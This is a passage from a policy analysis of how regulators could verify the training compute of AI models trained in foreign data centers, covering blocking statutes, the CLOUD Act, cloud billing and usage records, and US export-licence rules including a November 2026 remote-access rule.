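Suppose an American regulator asks a court to enforce its demand for the logs of the 16,000-chip run, and the data center is in France. The logs are important because they could show whether the developer left out 12,800 chips, but they originated in France, and the French government may object. The regulator could improve its chances by asking for weekly chip counts and average utilisation instead of every log. The court also needs jurisdiction over whoever holds the records. It would have jurisdiction over an American developer and over an American cloud company, which the CLOUD Act obliges to produce data it stores abroad, but probably not over a Riyadh operator with no American business.

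American courts often order parties to produce records despite these laws. Before its 2022 reform, France's blocking statute was so ineffective in the United States that it risked falling into disuse, according to Jones Day's *France Adopts New Decree Reinforcing the Effectiveness of French Blocking Statute* (2022). In one exception, *Pitt v Jolie* (2024), a California court told the parties to use the Hague Convention after the French authorities had given an opinion.

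A court that orders a company to produce records may still hesitate to punish it if it can't comply. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers*, a 1958 case about Swiss bank records, the Supreme Court ruled that a judge shouldn't have dismissed a company's claim when Swiss law had prevented the company from disclosing the records despite its good-faith efforts. The judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. A compute rule could likewise be harsher on developers that never tried to get permission to disclose their records.

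### How often states enforce blocking laws

Foreign judges are more willing to override a blocking law if nobody seems to enforce it. The English High Court refused to give effect to the French statute in June 2024 because it saw no real risk of prosecution. In September 2025 an Ontario court gave the same reason when it ordered the French cloud company OVH to disclose customer data, according to Rouhette and colleagues. The OVH order is more worrying for data center operators because it concerned records a cloud company held about its customers.

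The judges had some grounds for doubt, because French courts had enforced the statute only once, with a €10,000 fine, according to Hausfeld's *Document production under the lens*, written soon after the 2022 reform. The French government has since tried to change this impression. At the Paris roundtable, the head of SISSE, the agency that advises companies on the statute, said that referrals had risen fivefold since the reform and that companies and foreign parties had complied with the statute in 95% of the cases in which SISSE gave an opinion.

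These are the agency's own figures, and they measure compliance only among companies that asked it for advice. They may be a poor guide to the risk of prosecution for companies that didn't. The head of SISSE also warned that a lack of publicised cases doesn't mean there are none. A bill submitted in March 2026 would raise the maximum fine to €5 million or 10% of turnover, which would make the statute harder for foreign judges to dismiss.

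China has begun using its blocking rules more openly. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* describes a 2026 order not to comply with American sanctions. In May 2026, China also blocked a European demand for records in the Nuctech case.

### A foreign ban as a defence in the EU

When the Commission asked for the Nuctech emails stored in China, the company's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries said that complying would break Chinese law, including Article 36. The President of the EU's General Court was unconvinced and refused to suspend the request in the General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). Four of his reasons matter for training records:

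- The subsidiaries hadn't shown that they were unable to open the emails from their own laptops.
- Chinese law banned disclosure only without permission, and they hadn't shown that they had applied for permission.
- Companies that choose to do business in the EU can't, in principle, rely on another country's rules to avoid EU law.
- If they could, they would have a reason to store their data abroad.

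The last two reasons apply well to offshore training runs. A developer chooses where to train, where to keep its logs and whether to sell in Europe, so it deserves little sympathy if it stores everything in China and then says it can't answer.

But this was only an interim order. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in March 2025, mainly because the companies hadn't shown that they would suffer serious and irreparable harm, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The main case was still pending in June 2026. At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said it had handed over data "under duress", as Crofts reported in *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid* (2026).

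On 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice declared the Commission's demands improper and forbade everyone to comply with them. Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, argues that the ban is unlikely to work as a defence in the EU, which has no doctrine that excuses a company for breaking the law because another state compelled it to. The declaration does weaken the General Court's point about permission, since Nuctech can now show an explicit ban. The regulations let Chinese citizens and organizations apply for an exemption, but it isn't clear that a Polish subsidiary could.

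Simmons & Simmons expect the final judgment to affect other EU enforcement, possibly including AI law. Even a clear ruling for the Commission wouldn't give the AI Office the same powers. Inspectors in foreign-subsidy cases can demand any information the inspected company can access, while an Article 91 request goes only to the model's provider. A provider that refused such a request because of a foreign ban would probably still face a fine.

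That fine could be far larger than the Chinese one. For a provider with €5 billion in turnover, the AI Act allows a fine of up to €150 million, compared with less than €1 million under Article 36. But a Chinese developer could also lose its business licence at home, and it may have few assets in Europe from which the Commission could collect. It might therefore reasonably choose to obey Chinese law and leave the European market.

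### Ways to respect both laws

Getting permission from the host state is the cleanest solution where there is a working procedure. France's SISSE took 17 days on average to give an opinion, and according to Jones Day it can specify which categories of documents a company may send. Swiss authorities usually handle exemption applications pragmatically, and at short notice if necessary, according to Müller. Approval is less predictable in China, which has no published procedure, although Beijing did agree to disclosure in its dispute with Washington over audit papers. Developers should ask before training starts, while they can still choose another country.

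A reviewer can sometimes read the records in the host state without taking copies. Yicai's *中国数据主权里程碑式案件* (2026) describes a Chinese AI company's attempt to arrange this. In 2020 the company settled a trade-secret dispute with an American competitor by agreeing to send its source code to a reviewer. A few weeks later, China restricted exports of that kind of technology. The company applied for an export permit in November, and the authorities refused it in January 2021. The company then offered an inspection in China, but the arbitrator in New York rejected the offer and eventually ordered the company to pay $70 million. In October 2026 a Chinese court refused to enforce the award.

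The account comes largely from the company's lawyers, and source code is more sensitive than a scheduler log. Still, the case suggests that a verifier should agree to on-site review before any dispute arises, because a developer that offers it during a dispute may look evasive.

On-site review also doesn't avoid every blocking law. Article 36 bans providing data to a foreign authority without approval, whether or not the data leaves China, so an AI Office official reading logs in Shenzhen would probably need approval too. In Switzerland, the visit itself could be an offence. A local auditor whom both governments accept would be safer, if the host state lets the auditor report the result.

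The auditor may need to report only summary figures. In the running example, the developer declares 6.9 million chip-hours but uses 34.6 million. One independently checked total would expose the lie without revealing anything about the model, the engineers or other tenants. The total is still data, so Article 36 could apply to it, but a host state has less reason to withhold one number than a complete set of logs. Someone with access to the original records has to check the total, because a summary from the developer would only repeat its declaration.

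A developer can send copies of its logs to the verifier's country throughout the training run, so that they are already there when a request arrives. Article 36 applies to data stored in China, so it doesn't cover a copy stored in Frankfurt, but sending the original from China still requires approval. Exporting the copy can also require clearance. If Chinese regulators classify the logs as "important data", sending them abroad in breach of the export rules can lead to a fine of up to RMB 10 million.

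The Swiss ruling of 2021 shows why it matters where a copy is kept. The chairman of an asset management company flew to the United States with 109 client files on a USB stick and had them handed to the Justice Department. Some of the files were already available in a third country, but the court upheld his conviction and CHF 10,000 fine because the data was also in Switzerland and he had started his journey there. Some legal scholars argue that data already abroad can be used freely in foreign proceedings. According to Müller, the court said this could apply only to data in the country conducting the proceedings, not to data in a third country. A developer should therefore keep the copies in the verifier's own country, have local staff hand them over, and get Swiss legal advice first.

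Copies made during the run are harder to rewrite later, but they can be incomplete from the start. The developer in the example could send Frankfurt accurate logs for 3,200 chips and none for the other 12,800. To prevent this, the operator would have to send its own record of every chip it allotted to the developer, and the rental contract would have to allow that disclosure.

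## Cloud providers' billing and usage records as evidence

A cloud company has to track how many chips each customer rents and for how long to bill them. If a developer trains on rented chips, these records give a verifier a count of chips and hours that doesn't come from the developer. The records are weaker evidence of what the chips were doing, and most regulators have no direct legal way to get them from abroad.

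### What a cloud company records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and privacy policies to determine what cloud companies know about their customers. The companies already record who the customer is, what hardware it rents, for how many hours, how much power the cluster draws and how much data moves between servers. Some also measure how heavily each chip is used. Cloud services are normally designed so that the provider can't inspect the customer's code or training data.

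| Record | What it helps to establish | Usually held | Usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and reserved capacity | Number of chips, dates, price | Centrally | Years |
| Chip-hours billed | Chips × time | Centrally | Years |
| Scheduler events | Which jobs ran on which chips | On site or in a regional system | Weeks to months |
| Chip measurements | Utilisation | On site or in a regional system | Days in full detail, months as averages |
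| Network data | Which chips worked together | On site, with billed totals held centrally | Days to months |
| Power readings | A rough check on chips and time | On site | Varies |

The last two columns are estimates from common practice, because no major provider publishes exactly how it meters and bills its customers. Companies keep invoices for years because tax and accounting laws require it. Detailed measurements take up a lot of storage, so companies keep less detail as the data ages. Amazon's monitoring service, for example, has long kept one-minute readings for 15 days and hourly ones for 15 months. A verifier that requests records a year after a training run in Riyadh will probably find the chip-hours billed on file at the company's headquarters, but not the minute-by-minute record of chip activity.

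Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing data. Names and addresses are easier to fake, so a cloud company may know that somebody rented 16,000 chips without knowing which developer is using them.

### From chip-hours to a range

In the running example, the cloud company bills the developer for 16,000 H100s over 90 days, or 34.6 million chip-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds, the chip's peak speed and a plausible utilisation gives a range:

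34.56 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.30 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

34.56 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.50 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer declared 3,200 chips, which is 6.9 million chip-hours. The bill shows that it rented more than that, whatever the utilisation. If all the rented chips were training the model, a total below 10²⁵ FLOP is also very implausible, because even 20% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

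The range is too wide to settle smaller disputes. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 4 × 10²⁵ and still fall within it. Near the EU threshold, a bill for between 5.6 and 9.4 million H100-hours is consistent with a total on either side of 10²⁵, again assuming 30–50% utilisation. An honest developer whose bill is in that band needs usage records to show that it is under the threshold.

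The invoice also doesn't show the number format used in training, which adds more uncertainty. At the H100's 8-bit peak speed, the same bill would give 7.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. Those figures are probably too high, because developers tend to achieve a smaller share of the 8-bit peak.

Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation a "theoretical" estimate and contrast it with an "empirical" one based on measurements from the hardware. Empirical estimates are better, but a verifier has to know what each instrument measures. The most common "GPU utilisation" reading is the share of time a chip is busy. It can be close to 100% while the chip runs at 40% of its peak speed, and using it in the formula would inflate the estimate in the example to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counters for the parts of the chip that multiply matrices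 are more accurate, although they also count recomputation, which developers can leave out of the EU total.

Both kinds of estimate give an upper limit for a single training run, because some of the operations may belong to other work. Customers also pay for reserved chips that are idle or broken.

Cloud providers can easily set a screening threshold too high. Heim and colleagues say that reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If utilisation is measured against the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips could therefore miss many reportable runs.

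### Training or serving users

A chip-hour costs the same whether the chip is training a model or answering users' questions, so a verifier can't use an invoice to disprove a developer's claim that 12,800 of its chips were serving users.

The cloud company can test this with its network data. Chips training one model exchange results constantly, so a run on 16,000 chips would show heavy traffic across the whole group. Chips that serve users work in much smaller groups and send their answers out of the data center. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilisation, with little traffic to the internet. If the 12,800 chips kept exchanging data with the other 3,200 and sent almost nothing outside, the developer's explanation would be hard to believe.

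Automatic classification is promising but unproven at this scale. Software trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing center identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95% accuracy. Telling training apart from serving is a different task, and researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest that cloud companies ask customers to declare what they are running and investigate when the measurements don't match.

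A dishonest developer could disguise its run, for example by sending fake traffic or using the chips less efficiently, but this would make an already expensive run cost more. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it looks a lot like serving users even without a disguise. Many of the chips spend their time generating text, as they would for users, but the text stays inside the cluster and the model learns from it. If the developer says the 12,800 chips were running experiments, network data could show that they formed separate groups, but not whether the work contributed to the final model.

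### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators in a drugs case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016, holding that the warrant didn't reach data in Ireland. Congress changed the law in March 2018 while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then closed it as moot.

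The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to produce a customer's data and records that are in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are stored abroad. US authorities could often have obtained central billing records before then, since Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States even while it fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act matters more for scheduler logs and measurements that stay in a foreign data center.

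"Control" usually means a legal right to obtain the record, though some American courts also accept a practical ability to get it. An American cloud company would normally control the logs of a Saudi data center it runs through a wholly owned subsidiary. If it rents space from Humain instead, it controls the logs of its own chips but probably not Humain's electricity readings, unless its contract gives it a right to them.

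The act doesn't give investigators a new kind of order. It extends the orders available under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires more justification for more sensitive information:

- A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and types of service.
- Other records about the customer, such as detailed usage logs, generally need a court order tied to an ongoing criminal investigation.
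- The customer's code and training data generally need a criminal search warrant.

The provider must also be subject to American jurisdiction and offer its services to the public. These conditions exclude a local operator with no American business and a developer's private data center, although an American authority with suitable powers could demand the private data center's records directly from the developer.

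### Can a regulator use these laws?

An American regulator can use the CLOUD Act to subpoena basic customer records without a criminal case, if another statute gives it the power to issue administrative subpoenas. BIS has that power for export investigations. It could probably learn who rented the chips, when they rented them and how they paid. It is less clear whether the "session times" it can subpoena would include a record of 34.6 million chip-hours, and no court seems to have decided this for chip rentals. BIS could not get utilisation records this way without a criminal investigation.

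The CLOUD Act gives foreign regulators almost no access to cloud providers' billing and usage records. The United States has agreements under the act with the United Kingdom and Australia that let investigators send orders directly to providers in the other country, but only for serious crime.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since August 2026, is similarly limited to criminal proceedings. It lets judges and prosecutors in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the data is stored, normally within ten days or within eight hours in an emergency. The AI Office can't use these orders because a false compute figure leads to an administrative fine under the AI Act. A bare chip rental might not be covered anyway, because the regulation applies to data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service.

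Asking for the developer's consent is more practical. American law lets a provider disclose a customer's records if the customer agrees, so the AI Office could ask the developer to authorise the cloud company to send the chip-hour total directly to the Office, leaving the developer no chance to edit it. The developer could refuse, arguing that Article 91 only obliges it to supply information itself, but it would have little reason to if its declaration were accurate.

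### Cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues want governments to make cloud companies intermediaries in AI regulation, much as banks are in the fight against money laundering. The companies would secure the models, keep records of large customers' usage, verify what those customers declare, and cut off customers that break the rules.

Verification would start with the developer declaring the work it plans to run. The cloud company would compare this declaration with its own measurements, ask about any mismatch and refer unresolved cases to the regulator. In the example, the developer would have declared 3,200 chips but been billed for 16,000, so the company would ask about the other 12,800. The company could also refuse to supply the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government of a large run.

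This arrangement suits offshore training runs because the cloud company already has access to the building and the logs, so the regulator only needs power over the company. But the regulator would then be relying on the company's honesty, and Heim and colleagues accept that regulators would have to supervise the cloud companies too, with spot checks and perhaps licences.

Developers could try to evade the checks by splitting a run between providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a next-generation model would need about ten times the compute of its predecessor, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below a threshold set just above current models. This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because many leading models are close to or below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need only two providers. The 16,000-chip run would need five to keep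 each part under the EU threshold.

Providers could partly solve this by comparing their customer lists. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It would flag a developer that was near the threshold at one provider and renting heavily from another. It works only if both providers take part and the developer uses an identity they can match.

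### The 2024 customer-identification proposal

The United States came closest to such a system in January 2024. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. These requirements would have applied to the companies' data centers abroad as well as those in the United States.

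A company would have had 15 days to report after such a deal took place or after it learned of one. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), being aware of a high probability counted as knowledge, so a company couldn't avoid reporting by declining to ask. The report would have included:

- the customer's name, address, payment details and ultimate owner
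- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- the model of AI chip

The list left out the number of chips, the utilisation and the location of the data center. Commerce could have requested more information, again with a 15-day deadline, and would have needed it to check the estimate.

Two examples in the proposal fit common offshore arrangements. An American company that trained a model for a foreign customer on equipment in somebody else's building would have had to report. Cloud credits would also have counted, so an American investor that paid for its stake in a foreign developer with computing time would have had to report a large run.

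Foreign resellers of American cloud services also had to identify their customers and report large training runs to the American company, which would pass the reports on. The American company had to suspend a reseller that didn't comply. Companies that commented on an earlier version of the plan argued that the rules shouldn't treat a provider's foreign subsidiaries as American.

The proposal would have covered foreign developers training abroad on an American company's chips, a case that BIS's separate reporting rule missed. It didn't fix a compute threshold, but the executive order behind it set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At that level, the 40,000-chip run would have been reportable but the 16,000-chip run would not. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a $173 million rental, the fine could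 have reached about $346 million, far more than the state laws allow.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* describes a duty to keep related records for at least two years. That minimum would have been longer than providers keep most usage logs, but shorter than the five years the European Commission has to act under the AI Act.

Commerce doesn't seem to have adopted the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The training reports were based on the 2023 order that President Trump later rescinded, although the identity checks were also based on an order he had signed in 2021.

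According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat cloud services as exports when the House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to let it regulate remote access to controlled chips. Latham & Watkins reports that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In mid-November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) still described it only as having passed the House.

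BIS issued a new rule days later without waiting for the bill. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To find out whether they need a licence, operators must identify their customers' parent companies and add up the capacity they provide to those customers. A compute verifier would want some of the same records, but the rule gives operators little reason to add up the capacity they provide to an American, European or Emirati developer.

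### Secrecy, shared ownership and local operators

**Customer secrecy.** Industry strongly opposed the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, warned that it would harm users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, added in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive.

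Heim and Egan reply that cloud companies already collect usage data for billing, so controls based on it don't require any loss of privacy. This is only partly convincing, because giving the data to a government is different from using it for billing, and developers treat their compute use as a trade secret. A better answer is to limit what the cloud company discloses. It could report one total for each large customer, or report only when a customer's declaration doesn't match its metered usage. Much of the opposition was also to identity checks on every foreign customer, while a compute rule needs to cover only the few that rent thousands of chips.

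Foreign customers may still distrust a system that reports to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report to the customer's own government instead, if it is a US ally and the two governments share some of the information. An American cloud company could then report a French developer's chip-hours to a European authority, even if the training run took place in Johor, Malaysia.

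The Stored Communications Act generally stops cloud companies from volunteering customer records to the government. A bipartisan bill introduced in June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill could protect companies that report suspicious customers, but it wouldn't require any company to look for them.

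Billing records can be weaker evidence when a cloud provider owns all or part of the AI developer. When Google trains a model in its own data center, the bill is at most an internal transfer. A cloud company with a large stake in a developer also has a reason to help it hide a run. To address this, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and limits on the closest partnerships. Direct inspection would be the most useful of these, but in a foreign data center it needs the host state's consent.

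US companies operate nearly half of foreign data center projects by investment value, but a rule for American cloud companies would miss most of the rest. The 2024 proposal's reseller duties wouldn't have filled this gap, because they would have applied to a Gulf company that resold Amazon's services but not to one that rented out its own chips. Heim and Egan warn that strict rules might also drive customers to local operators that own their chips.

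Richardson and colleagues see regulation through data center operators as a complement to export controls, because it can reach chips that have already left the United States. For operators that American law can't reach, Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that don't supervise their cloud companies. An operator in Riyadh that needs more Nvidia chips would then have a strong reason to keep billing and usage records and share them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this approach could hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips.

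## Export licences for AI chips as a source of information

An operator in Riyadh that owns its chips can usually ignore an American subpoena, but it needs an American export licence to get more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues these licences, can ask questions before it grants one, and since November 2026 it has also had a reason to ask who rents the chips remotely. BIS will probably learn a lot about which chips are abroad and who uses them, but it still doesn't collect data on the training compute of individual models.

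### How export law follows a chip

The US Export Administration Regulations still apply to a chip after its first sale. Sending it out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. A change of user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. An operator in Johor may therefore need a US licence to sell its H100s to the data center next door.

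Many of these chips never enter the United States, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. The United States still claims authority over their export under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or equipment. Another government could dispute this claim, but few buyers want to challenge it, because BIS can cut off their supply.

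Some licence requirements depend on the country of destination. Others, called end-use and end-user controls, depend on who the buyer is or how they will use the chip. These usually apply when the seller has "knowledge" of that use or user, which includes being aware that it is highly probable. Since November 2023, for example, a company headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery in Malaysia. Many companies wondered in 2025 whether this still applied, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Data centers that had received such chips without a licence did not have to stop using them, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. BIS may therefore have no licence file for some of the chips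 now running in Southeast Asia.

BIS can attach conditions to a licence because it is free to refuse one. It can limit who uses the chips, require reports or insist on access for inspectors. A buyer that breaks a condition violates export law, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. A foreign operator may worry more about the Entity List, the trade blacklist that now includes Megaspeed, because a listed company can find it very hard to buy American technology.

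The regulations also require companies to keep export records for five years, much longer than cloud companies keep most usage data. This rule covers orders, invoices and shipping papers but not ordinarily scheduler logs, so BIS would have to make keeping the logs a condition of the licence. It should do this before delivery, when it has the most leverage. Once the chips are in Riyadh, BIS can threaten to refuse a licence for the operator's next order but, unlike some nuclear suppliers, it has no general right to take back what it has already let the operator buy.

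### Earlier plans for licensing data centers

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing programme to data centers in specified countries. The programme lets foreign buyers that BIS has vetted in advance, called validated end users, receive agreed goods without a licence for each shipment. Data centers had to describe their ownership, customers and security, send regular reports and accept visits by American officials. The United States could also seek assurances from the host government. The visits would have been most useful to a verifier, because the operator had to agree to them before it got the chips.

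The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that the rule also divided validated data centers into two groups. "Universal" validated end users, from the United States and certain allies, could have built data centers almost anywhere under one authorisation. "National" ones could have been headquartered in any country not under an arms embargo, but BIS would have approved them only for specified locations. Most countries would have had a cap of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 for buyers without either status.

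The Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed to know its model's training compute to tell whether it could send the weights to a data center abroad, and BIS would have had a reason to check that figure. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. No threshold in US export law now seems to depend on a model's training compute.

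In January 2026 BIS allowed some sales of advanced chips to China, on conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). For each chip, the quantity a seller ships to China and Macau can be at most half the quantity it ships to customers for use in the United States, and a third party has to test the chips. The buyer must also use "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and the licence application has to list remote users. Chip licences therefore already require customer checks, but BIS would struggle to find out how well a data center in Shenzhen carries them out.

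### Conditions on licences for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that need licences for advanced chips. The licences are confidential, because American law protects licensing information unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The public learns about their conditions mainly from announcements, which give few details.

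In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly a month at 40% utilisation. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but didn't publish what the companies have to report. A verifier could get the chip count from a list of chips and find out which developers to ask from a list of tenants, but it couldn't get a compute figure from either.

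When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it said that a binding agreement gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about secure and responsible use of the technology. In May 2025 the UAE also committed to aligning its national security rules more closely with American ones and preventing the diversion of American technology. These promises are mostly about keeping chips and model weights away from China. The UAE could honour them all even if a developer in Abu Dhabi understated its compute to the EU.

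None of the announcements seems to give American officials a right to visit the Gulf data centers, although a confidential licence could. BIS has long had an officer in Dubai who checks how local buyers use American goods.

G42 is exempt from licensing until 2027, so conditions on its new purchases can't be set in a licence, the most obvious place for them. Any duty to report those purchases would have to come from the terms of the exemption or from an agreement between the two governments.

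### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service.

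The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the party doing so knows that they will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

The new licence requirement covers data centers anywhere in the world, including in Johor, Riyadh or Frankfurt, if enough of their capacity goes to Chinese customers. Some press accounts miss this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, summarizes the rule as restricting sales to third-party data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", but data centers in those countries already needed licences.

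"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip speed. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator has to count the capacity at a single data center or across "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three connected buildings in Johor may therefore have to count their capacity together.

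It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary refers to power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If two unrelated Chinese developers each rent capacity worth 7 million TPP in the same building, the operator's duty depends on which reading is right. The law firm recommends that companies use the comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027, to ask BIS about the threshold and how to add up capacity.

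An operator may need a licence when the use of its chips changes, even if it bought them legally and hasn't moved them. For example, a Malaysian operator that buys 2,000 H100s for local banks needs a licence if it later rents 1,000 of them to a developer from Shenzhen. The operator therefore has to keep track of its customers for as long as it has the chips, which helps a verifier because a one-time check at the border would miss the new customer.

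Data centers that were already providing this much capacity to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat may do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But to confirm that a customer qualifies for the exemption, the operator needs to know what the chips are doing, which it can't learn from its billing records.

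A seller also needs a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), or to transfer them within one of those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting colleagues. Chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers them files reports, which Stan says are due monthly. So Amazon could keep supplying its own data centers in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor would have to apply for one.

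BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting of the companies involved. Host governments may resent this pressure, but it gives them a reason to help American officials with their checks.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan's outlet that they had never seen this before. It may cause practical problems, because BIS did not draft the unclear terms it now has to explain to operators.

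### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) bases TPP on a chip's peak speed and the length of the numbers it works with. In simple terms, it multiplies the speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. For the H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so multiplying speed by bit length gives almost the same result. BIS can therefore rate a chip without knowing which number format a developer will use.

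The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, 760 chips perform:

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

At that rate, a developer would need about 385 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. It could pass 10²³ FLOP, above which the EU normally counts a model as general-purpose, in about four days.

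This threshold is low compared with earlier American proposals. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered only clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, which would take about 133 times as many H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so roughly 330 of them are enough to reach the lower threshold.

A low threshold suits verification, because a Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model on rented chips abroad will nearly always need more than 760 H100s. The 16,000 chips in the running example total about 253 million TPP, 21 times the threshold. To avoid a licence, the developer would have to spread them over at least 22 data centers that don't count as linked. Training one model across 22 sites is difficult, and connecting the sites might also make them count as "linked". This is doubtful, though, if the developer itself sets up the connections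 between data centers that belong to unrelated operators.

The threshold measures computing capacity. An aggregate TPP figure depends on the number of chips and their speed, but not on how long a training run lasts or how fully it uses the chips. The same 760 chips would count as twelve million TPP whether they trained a model for a year or sat idle.

### What BIS learns and what it misses

BIS requires chip sellers and data centers to investigate their customers and anyone in an arms-embargoed country who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. This makes it harder for a Chinese developer to rent chips through a shell company.

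The amount BIS learns depends on who trains and where. The table assumes 16,000 H100s that a supplier delivers after the rule took effect.

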